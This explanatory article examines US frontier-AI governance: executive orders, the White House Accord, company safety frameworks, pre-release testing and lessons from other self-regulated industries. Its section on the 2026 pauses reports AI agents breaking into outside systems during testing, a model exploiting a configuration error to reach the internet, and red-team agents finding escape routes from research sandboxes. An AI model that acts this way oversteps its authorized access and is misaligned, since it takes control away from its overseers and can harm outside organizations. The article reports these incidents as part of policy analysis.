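# Self-regulation or statute for frontier AI in the United States, and the argument from competition with China

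## What is the dispute about?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on vast amounts of text and other data, then sell access to them for programming, research, writing and other work. Legislators usually define these models by the computing power used to train them, because a company can calculate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Many laws and bills cover only developers whose revenue or spending exceeds a set amount, which leaves out start-ups and universities.

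Congress has never passed a safety statute for frontier models. The question of whether it should became much more pressing in 2026, when AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) broke into the systems of outside organizations. Opponents of broad rules mainly argue that such rules would make the United States lose its lead over China.

### Four ways to govern a dangerous model

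Suppose a developer finishes training a model and finds in its own tests that the model can break into hospital networks without human help. What should happen next depends on which of four options the country has chosen.

Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and check their own safety rules, and breaking those rules does not in itself carry a legal penalty. A developer uses its own policy to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back.

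A statute with narrow safeguards would cover only the gravest risks. It would require the developer to follow a written safety plan, report serious incidents to the government and let an external auditor check its controls. In some versions, an official could also halt the model in an emergency.

A sweeping statute requires government review or approval before a developer can release a model, or bans some kinds of AI development. The strictest proposals would stop developers from training some models at all.

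Existing powers are the criminal, consumer-protection, liability, procurement and trade laws already in force, none of which Congress wrote with frontier AI in mind. Under these laws, the developer could release the model, and prosecutors, regulators or the hospitals' lawyers would mostly act only after someone had been harmed.

Narrow and sweeping statutes can look alike, because a narrow one may also include a power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But if officials do nothing, a developer can release its model under narrow safeguards and cannot under an approval requirement. That difference matters a great deal if the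 agency in charge is slow, short of experts or under political pressure.

A government can also combine the options, and the Trump administration's present policy is a mixture of self-regulation and existing powers.

### Federal policy since 2023

The first federal step was voluntary. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to test their models before release and share information about risks.

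Biden went further that October with Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to require developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. These disclosures were mandatory, but companies did not need permission to release a model.

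President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office and less than fifteen months after it was signed. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published that July, says that American companies "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". But the White House also conceded in the plan that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood", and asked federal agencies to help build up the science of testing them. It wanted to steer federal money away from states with burdensome rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" AI laws. A further order in December 2025 pressed for a single national framework.

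In 2026 the administration moved some way back toward testing before release. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it went to other trusted partners. The scheme covers models with advanced hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using classified tests rather than the computing thresholds common in other AI laws. Under one clause, nothing in the section on testing authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Another directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under long-standing fraud and hacking statutes.

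On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditing.

### What "Super Intelligence" means

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in federal agencies' official documents. He had complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as TechCentral.ie reported in *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*.

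The change of name does not alter what the law covers. The order gives the new term the same scope as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law, according to the text printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by humans, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Software that recommends films would qualify. Researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. A bill in Congress to ban artificial superintelligence defines it by abilities such as resisting shutdown. The Accord on Super Intelligence and the proposed ban on superintelligence therefore concern different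 sets of machines.

A new federal definition may follow. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one for Congress to enact. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, but a draft may well exist, because the order required Kratsios to submit it only to the president. In late November Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, but neither the commission nor the White House explained how, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

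### How Washington makes a rule, and how it can fail to

All the federal steps since 2023 came from the White House, which helps explain why so little of the policy has lasted. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page defines an executive order as a directive from the president to officials in the executive branch. An order can place duties on a private company only where an existing statute gives the president that power, which is why Biden needed the Defense Production Act. The next president can cancel the order with a signature. A statute has to pass both the House and the Senate, binds companies directly, and stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

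The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to pass it without a recorded vote, and it passes unless even one senator objects, so this route suits bills that no senator wants to fight.

Contested bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, because senators can keep debate going on most bills until 60 of the 100 vote to end it. After the 2024 election, Republicans had a majority of about 53 seats, too few to pass most legislation quickly, as AsiaOne noted in *Trump's Republicans hold narrow edge in fight for US House majority*. The 60-vote threshold comes from Senate practice, not the Constitution, and a simple majority of senators can abolish it. Some tax and spending bills can pass without 60 votes under a separate budget procedure, but safety duties for AI developers would be hard to fit into it.

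A bill that passes both chambers goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto only if two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber agree. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

The president has to accept or reject a bill as a whole, so legislators attach disputed measures to bills that the government cannot easily do without, often the annual defense bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties were trying that month to add limits on chip exports to the defense bill. Legislators could attach an AI safety measure in the same way.

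Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or set a single national standard that displaces stricter state laws. Much of the bargaining over a narrow federal law is about this choice. Since several states already have AI laws, a federal bill with weak duties and strong preemption could leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now.

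### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, though the House count took another month. After the Democrat won a recount in southern Minnesota by 317 votes, the party had won 260 seats to the Republicans' 173, according to CBS News' *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*. Two Louisiana seats remain open until runoffs on 12 December. No party has won a larger House majority since Democrats took 267 seats in 1990, according to Yoon's *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory* (2026). Democrats and the independents who vote with them will have 56 Senate seats, up from 47, to the Republicans' 44. Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

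AI played a larger part in the 2026 elections than in any earlier American election, mostly because of data centers. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress, another 33% called them a major factor, and 76% said they would oppose a new one in their community, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Crowell & Moring, like Lau and colleagues, instead describe the combined 56% as a figure for "AI and data centers", which makes it sound like a broader verdict on the technology. CBS News' own exit poll found that most voters expect AI to do more harm than good, but that data centers mattered less to them than the economy, fuel prices and corruption, according to the network's *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

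Lau and colleagues conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. The evidence is strong for data centers, because it includes more than 40 voter-approved ballot measures to restrict them as well as polls. It is weaker for frontier model safety, because a voter's anger about an electricity bill doesn't indicate a view on audits or emergency stop orders. The most direct figure comes from a Quinnipiac University poll that the Hindustan Times cited in September, in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter AI guardrails. But the figure doesn't show which guardrails they had in mind, and the word could cover anything from chatbots for children to catastrophic risk.

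### What the new majorities can and cannot pass

From January, Democrats will not need Republican help to choose which bills reach the floor, hold hearings or subpoena companies. Lau and colleagues report that AI developers' disclosure of safety incidents is already on the Democrats' oversight agenda. Democrats can also refuse to pass any bill that would override state AI laws. In the House, where 218 votes make a majority, they can pass whatever their own members will support.

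The Senate is harder. If the 60-vote threshold survives, the 56 Democrats will need four Republicans to pass an ordinary AI bill. Without the threshold, they could pass one without Republican votes, but the president could still veto it. With every member voting, an override would require every Democrat, 11 of the 44 Republican senators, and 30 House Republicans, or 28 if Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs.

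Just before the election, Trump told a podcast "I'll become Mr. Veto", but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", as NPR reported in *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). A statute that requires government approval for new models, or bans some of them, therefore has very little chance of becoming law before his term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind, either on his own or in response to a disaster.

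A narrow statute has a better chance of passing, but it would still be difficult. The FRONTIER Act has a Republican author and 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and in November more than two dozen House members joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. But Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, Obernolte's Democratic partner on the bill, has been rewriting it with broader reporting duties and much weaker preemption, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Each revision that pleases the new majority risks losing the Republican votes needed for a veto-proof bill, and perhaps the president's signature.

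If Congress passes nothing, the country keeps the one of the four options that Trump prefers, which relies mainly on the companies' own promises and existing law. State laws would still apply wherever they survive, and they may well multiply. Democrats also took six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

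## What have the companies promised?

The present policy relies on promises that companies have made in several documents. Each of the largest developers has its own safety policy, and six companies signed the Accord in September 2026. Some developers also let the government test models before release, a practice that the executive order of 2 June was meant to formalize.

### Company safety frameworks

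A company safety framework is a developer's written policy for handling models that could cause great harm. The developer names the capabilities it considers most dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. For each capability, it sets a threshold, the level of ability at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough, and lists the safeguards a model at that level needs. Staff test models during training and again before release. If a model reaches a threshold, the company has to put the safeguards in place or hold the model back.

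For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit human hackers, such as by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The policy requires OpenAI to have safeguards for a High model before releasing it. A Critical model also needs them during development, because someone could steal the model, or it could break into other systems, before release.

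OpenAI's staff report their test results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are strong enough, then makes a recommendation to the company's executives, who decide. A board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI's Astra model went through these steps in the summer of 2026. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI had designated Astra its first Critical model by early September. The company began releasing Astra to a limited set of customers on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

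So a model can reach the highest threshold and still go on sale with restrictions. Government officials also reviewed Astra, but OpenAI set the threshold, judged its own safeguards and made the final decision. Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI can loosen its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must acknowledge the change publicly.

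Companies sometimes take precautions that no federal law requires. For example, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

### The text of the Accord

The Accord is one page long. It begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), followed by four clauses.

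The first is about internal controls. Companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also agree to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This clause applies during training as well as after release. Several of the break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were still testing their models, so a rule that began at release would not have covered them.

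Under the second clause, each company assigns an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Banks have similar teams that check the work of other departments.

Under the third clause, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is a narrower question than whether the model is safe, because a company could pass with weak controls that work as designed.

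Finally, each company designates an independent committee of its board of directors. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, they left open the possibility of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

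The Accord has no penalties and, when signed, had no deadlines. It does not name an auditor or set a common method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. Companies do not have to publish their auditors' findings or submit them to the government, and none of the four clauses requires a company to hold back a model that fails an audit. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken promise as deception, but that power would come from consumer law, not the Accord.

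### Who signed

Trump signed alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, AMD chief executive Lisa Su, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The missing signatures from Amazon and Microsoft are notable because both companies train their own models and supply much of the computing power that other developers use.

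Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." AP noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. The Accord may therefore make the most difference at the signatories whose own policies covered the least.

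### Government testing before release

Some developers had agreed to government testing before the June order. On 5 May the administration announced agreements with several of them for early access to their models, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was the testing office. The White House then drafted a broader order, but shelved it after officials and companies worried that it would hold back innovation. That draft gave the government 90 days with each model, which the June order cut to 30.

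Under the order, whose text is in the policy archive AGORA, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can submit it for early government review and help choose the trusted partners that receive it next. The partners get early access partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure before attackers have similar tools.

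The National Security Agency's hacking tests for covered models are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly.

In return, companies get protection for their trade secrets and may see the government's assessment of their model, which could be valuable because intelligence agencies know things about hacking that companies do not. But the order does not give participants immunity from lawsuits or rule out a later government objection to a release.

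Officials presented the detailed framework to companies at the White House on 4 August and declined to publish it. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft and some smaller companies. There is no public list of members.

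Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed sources. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but one person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers are to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the government would keep detailed logs of access to the model, and even the developer's employees would have only limited use of it. These measures could address companies' internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals paid little attention to.

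The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that most worry U.S. officials. Some American makers of open-weight models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

Forlini and Axios between them identify five models that the government examined or otherwise dealt with around the time of release:

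| Model | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic | The government imposed export controls in June, then worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned to the market |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | OpenAI worked closely with the government before the launch on 9 July |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google | Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access before release |
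| Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI took part in a voluntary review before the September release |

Only the Astra release came after the August meeting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called that review a "productive process". The June cases were much less comfortable for the companies.

### How voluntary is the testing?

In June, the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its best models, and it took them offline while disputing the order (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI executives said at a briefing that the voluntary framework did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why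 You Can't Use Them*.

The June order's clause against mandatory licensing only prevents officials from reading the order's section on testing as authority for a licensing system. Officials keep their powers under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department had used against Anthropic. A developer that declines testing therefore has reason to wonder whether the government will use one of those powers instead.

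For this reason some opponents of regulation dislike the scheme as much as supporters of regulation do. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lawyers at the firm Skadden write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, objects mainly to the secrecy, arguing that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies can read it.

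### The case for self-regulation, and the reply

The White House said in June that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". At the signing of the Accord, Vice President JD Vance also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Defenders of self-regulation argue that companies can change their rules quickly, while a federal agency often takes more than a year to write one. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had determined whether the model was at the Critical level. They also argue that companies employ most of the people who understand these systems and can revise a test as soon as a new model makes it too easy, while a regulation that names particular tests could keep requiring them after they stop working. Finally, they argue that companies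 have a strong reason to be careful, because one whose model caused a disaster could lose its customers and face ruinous lawsuits.

The argument about speed is a good one, and even supporters of legislation usually leave technical details to standards that experts can update. The argument about the companies' own stake is weaker, because a developer would suffer only part of the harm from a serious attack on hospitals or banks, and much of the rest would fall on patients and depositors. Competition also discourages caution, because a developer that waits may lose business to one that doesn't. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that race dynamics were driving unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". He wants legal liability and regulation instead.

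Critics also point out that under the Accord companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, because a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year.

Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so this arrangement isn't necessarily unworkable. But after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a board to register, inspect and discipline those auditors. Executives can also go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts. No such board oversees AI auditors under the Accord, which is more concerning given the companies' uneven record on earlier promises.

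### Would coordinating on safety break antitrust law?

The signatories' promise to develop standards together raises a legal problem. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. If several developers agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat this as limiting output. Anyone who proved that such an agreement had harmed their business could collect three times their losses. AI companies have therefore sought an exemption from antitrust law so that they could share warnings, agree on safeguards and perhaps slow down together.

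Some lawyers think AI companies don't need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards and information exchanges against any harm to competition, and sharing safety test results does little harm. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission advised that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A group of companies can also describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. An exemption could let large developers agree on safety standards that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

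These arguments don't work as well for a joint slowdown. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defense because a defendant under the Sherman Act cannot argue that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who delayed their models to escape an unsafe race would be making a similar argument. They can probably share test results under present law, but they may well need help from Congress to agree on a pause.

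### What the signatories have done since September

In November, two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, made further promises abroad by joining the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration by governments and companies. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American government had not signed. The declaration is not binding, and the legal scholar Florian Martin-Bariteau argued in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it would fail unless regulators followed it up.

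Google and Nvidia joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December).

Work on the Accord itself has moved more slowly. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December, more than two months after the signing, the task force met representatives of all six companies and agreed on the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) summarizes the White House statement listing them.

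By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), described the meeting as adding "heft" to an accord that remains nonbinding. The deadlines make it easier to notice if a company has done nothing, but the White House listed no deadline for completing an audit or publishing the results.

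## How well has self-regulation worked?

It is too early to judge the Accord's results. But AI companies have made voluntary safety promises since 2023, and other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves for much longer.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

By the summer of 2024, 16 companies had signed the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House first obtained from seven of them. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft, and publish reports on what the models could and couldn't do. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how far the companies had visibly kept these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

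The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect threats from its own staff. Two of them separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The average company earned a "yes" on 53% of the questions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. Among the other companies that later signed the Accord, Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%, while xAI had not joined the 2023 commitments.

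Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 22.9%, but it is too high to fit their own company scores.) Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. By contrast, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise the models.

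A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that don't make images or audio passed automatically.

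The study can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, since the companies that scored best may have taken the same precautions without them. But Wang and colleagues identified a basic flaw in the design: the White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept their word. They recommended that companies publish a report within about six months of making such a promise. The Accord doesn't require such a report either.

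### Grades for the companies' safety policies

Companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including one to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Two signatories, Mistral of France and Z.ai of China (then called Zhipu), still had no full framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed. The weakest area was "existential safety", which includes plans for keeping AI systems under control. No company got more than a D+ in that area, according to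 the Future of Life Institute.

These grades are weaker evidence than the scores from Wang and colleagues, because the reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes people who share its concerns. Mistral complained that the approach penalizes open-weight models, whose business users can add their own safety controls.

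But some of the findings are about the content of the companies' policies, which anyone can check. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about releasing a model, and that OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold.

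### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In the best-known of these retreats, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The pledge had been part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published plans for safety work and reports on risk.

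Anthropic gave competition as its reason, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up no safer. This is a serious argument, and it is hard to answer with a voluntary rule.

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to delay a risky model. Any delay is worth 2 points to each of them because it lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt both. But a developer that delays alone loses 3 points' worth of customers to its rival.

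| | Rival delays | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Developer delays | 4 | −1 |
| Developer goes ahead | 5 | 0 |

The numbers are the developer's own score. If the developer expects its rival to delay, it scores higher by going ahead, because it benefits from the rival's caution and takes the rival's customers. If it expects the rival to go ahead, it still scores higher by going ahead, because otherwise it loses customers. The rival reasons the same way, so both go ahead and score 0, although each would have scored 4 if both had delayed.

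A penalty of more than 1 point for going ahead would make delay the better choice in both columns, but a promise without a penalty doesn't change the numbers. The central weakness of a voluntary rule is that companies have the strongest reason to abandon it when their rivals are close behind, which is also when they are most tempted to cut corners.

The example leaves out that real developers face the same choice repeatedly, so they can reward one another's restraint, and that some of their leaders care about safety for its own sake. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, has backed the idea of a slowdown and told technology leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He is right that a single company can slow down without permission, but if its competitors don't slow down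 too, it alone bears the losses.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies slowed down in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) on the models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, and restarted it on 28 August. Smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

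Anthropic took similar steps after its models breached other organizations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company disclosed that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, when a model it was training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, without any internet access.

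OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

These decisions are good evidence that companies sometimes put safety ahead of business. OpenAI held back an upgrade to its best model for weeks while it was competing with Anthropic for the same business customers, and no federal safety statute required it to. The pauses also gave it time to find and fix flaws.

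But they were short, and each followed an incident or a disappointing test, so they are little evidence of whether a company would hold back for six months or a year because of a danger that had not yet appeared. OpenAI may also have been worried about lawsuits and new legislation, in which case government contributed to its restraint.

Outsiders also had to rely on the companies' own accounts. OpenAI resumed training about three weeks before announcing it in a blog post on 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

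In August OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Shortly before, it had announced that Astra might have reached the framework's highest threshold for hacking. A rewrite can make rules stricter, and OpenAI was tightening its practices at the time. But under self-regulation a developer can tighten or loosen its rules just when they start to apply.

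### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

Evidence on self-regulation in AI covers only a few years, so it helps to look at industries that have tried it for longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies feared that public anger would lead to strict new laws. The main American trade association responded in 1988 with a program called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on pollution, worker safety and other matters. In the early years, however, they assessed their own progress without outside checks, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

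In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the program had reduced pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which industrial plants must report the toxic chemicals they release. They weighted the emissions of several thousand chemical plants between 1987 and 1996 by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size and line of business. They then compared the progress of members and non-members.

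Members of the program improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the program's reputation.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They found that participating in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the program. But in a companion study, they found that the program cut industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds.

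Both results could well be true. An explosion is obvious and expensive for the company, so managers have good reason to use any advice a program offers on preventing one. Extra emissions are much harder for the public to notice. AI companies may behave similarly, working to prevent embarrassing break-ins while neglecting precautions that outsiders can't see, such as protection against theft.

King and Lenox could measure the program's failure only because a statute made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined. Researchers have no comparable federal database of AI developers' precautions.

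### Nuclear operators and stockbrokers

Nuclear power companies seem to have done better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The institute inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. It grades the plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers.

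Joseph Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* why the companies took this seriously. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against nuclear power and shut down every plant. They also had a financial stake in one another's safety, because federal law makes all reactor operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Most sold electricity as regional monopolies, so they had few customers to lose by helping each other.

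INPO also had a government regulator behind it. Rees describes how the institute spent years criticizing the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left. INPO's pressure worked much better once the commission had shown what could happen to a company that ignored INPO.

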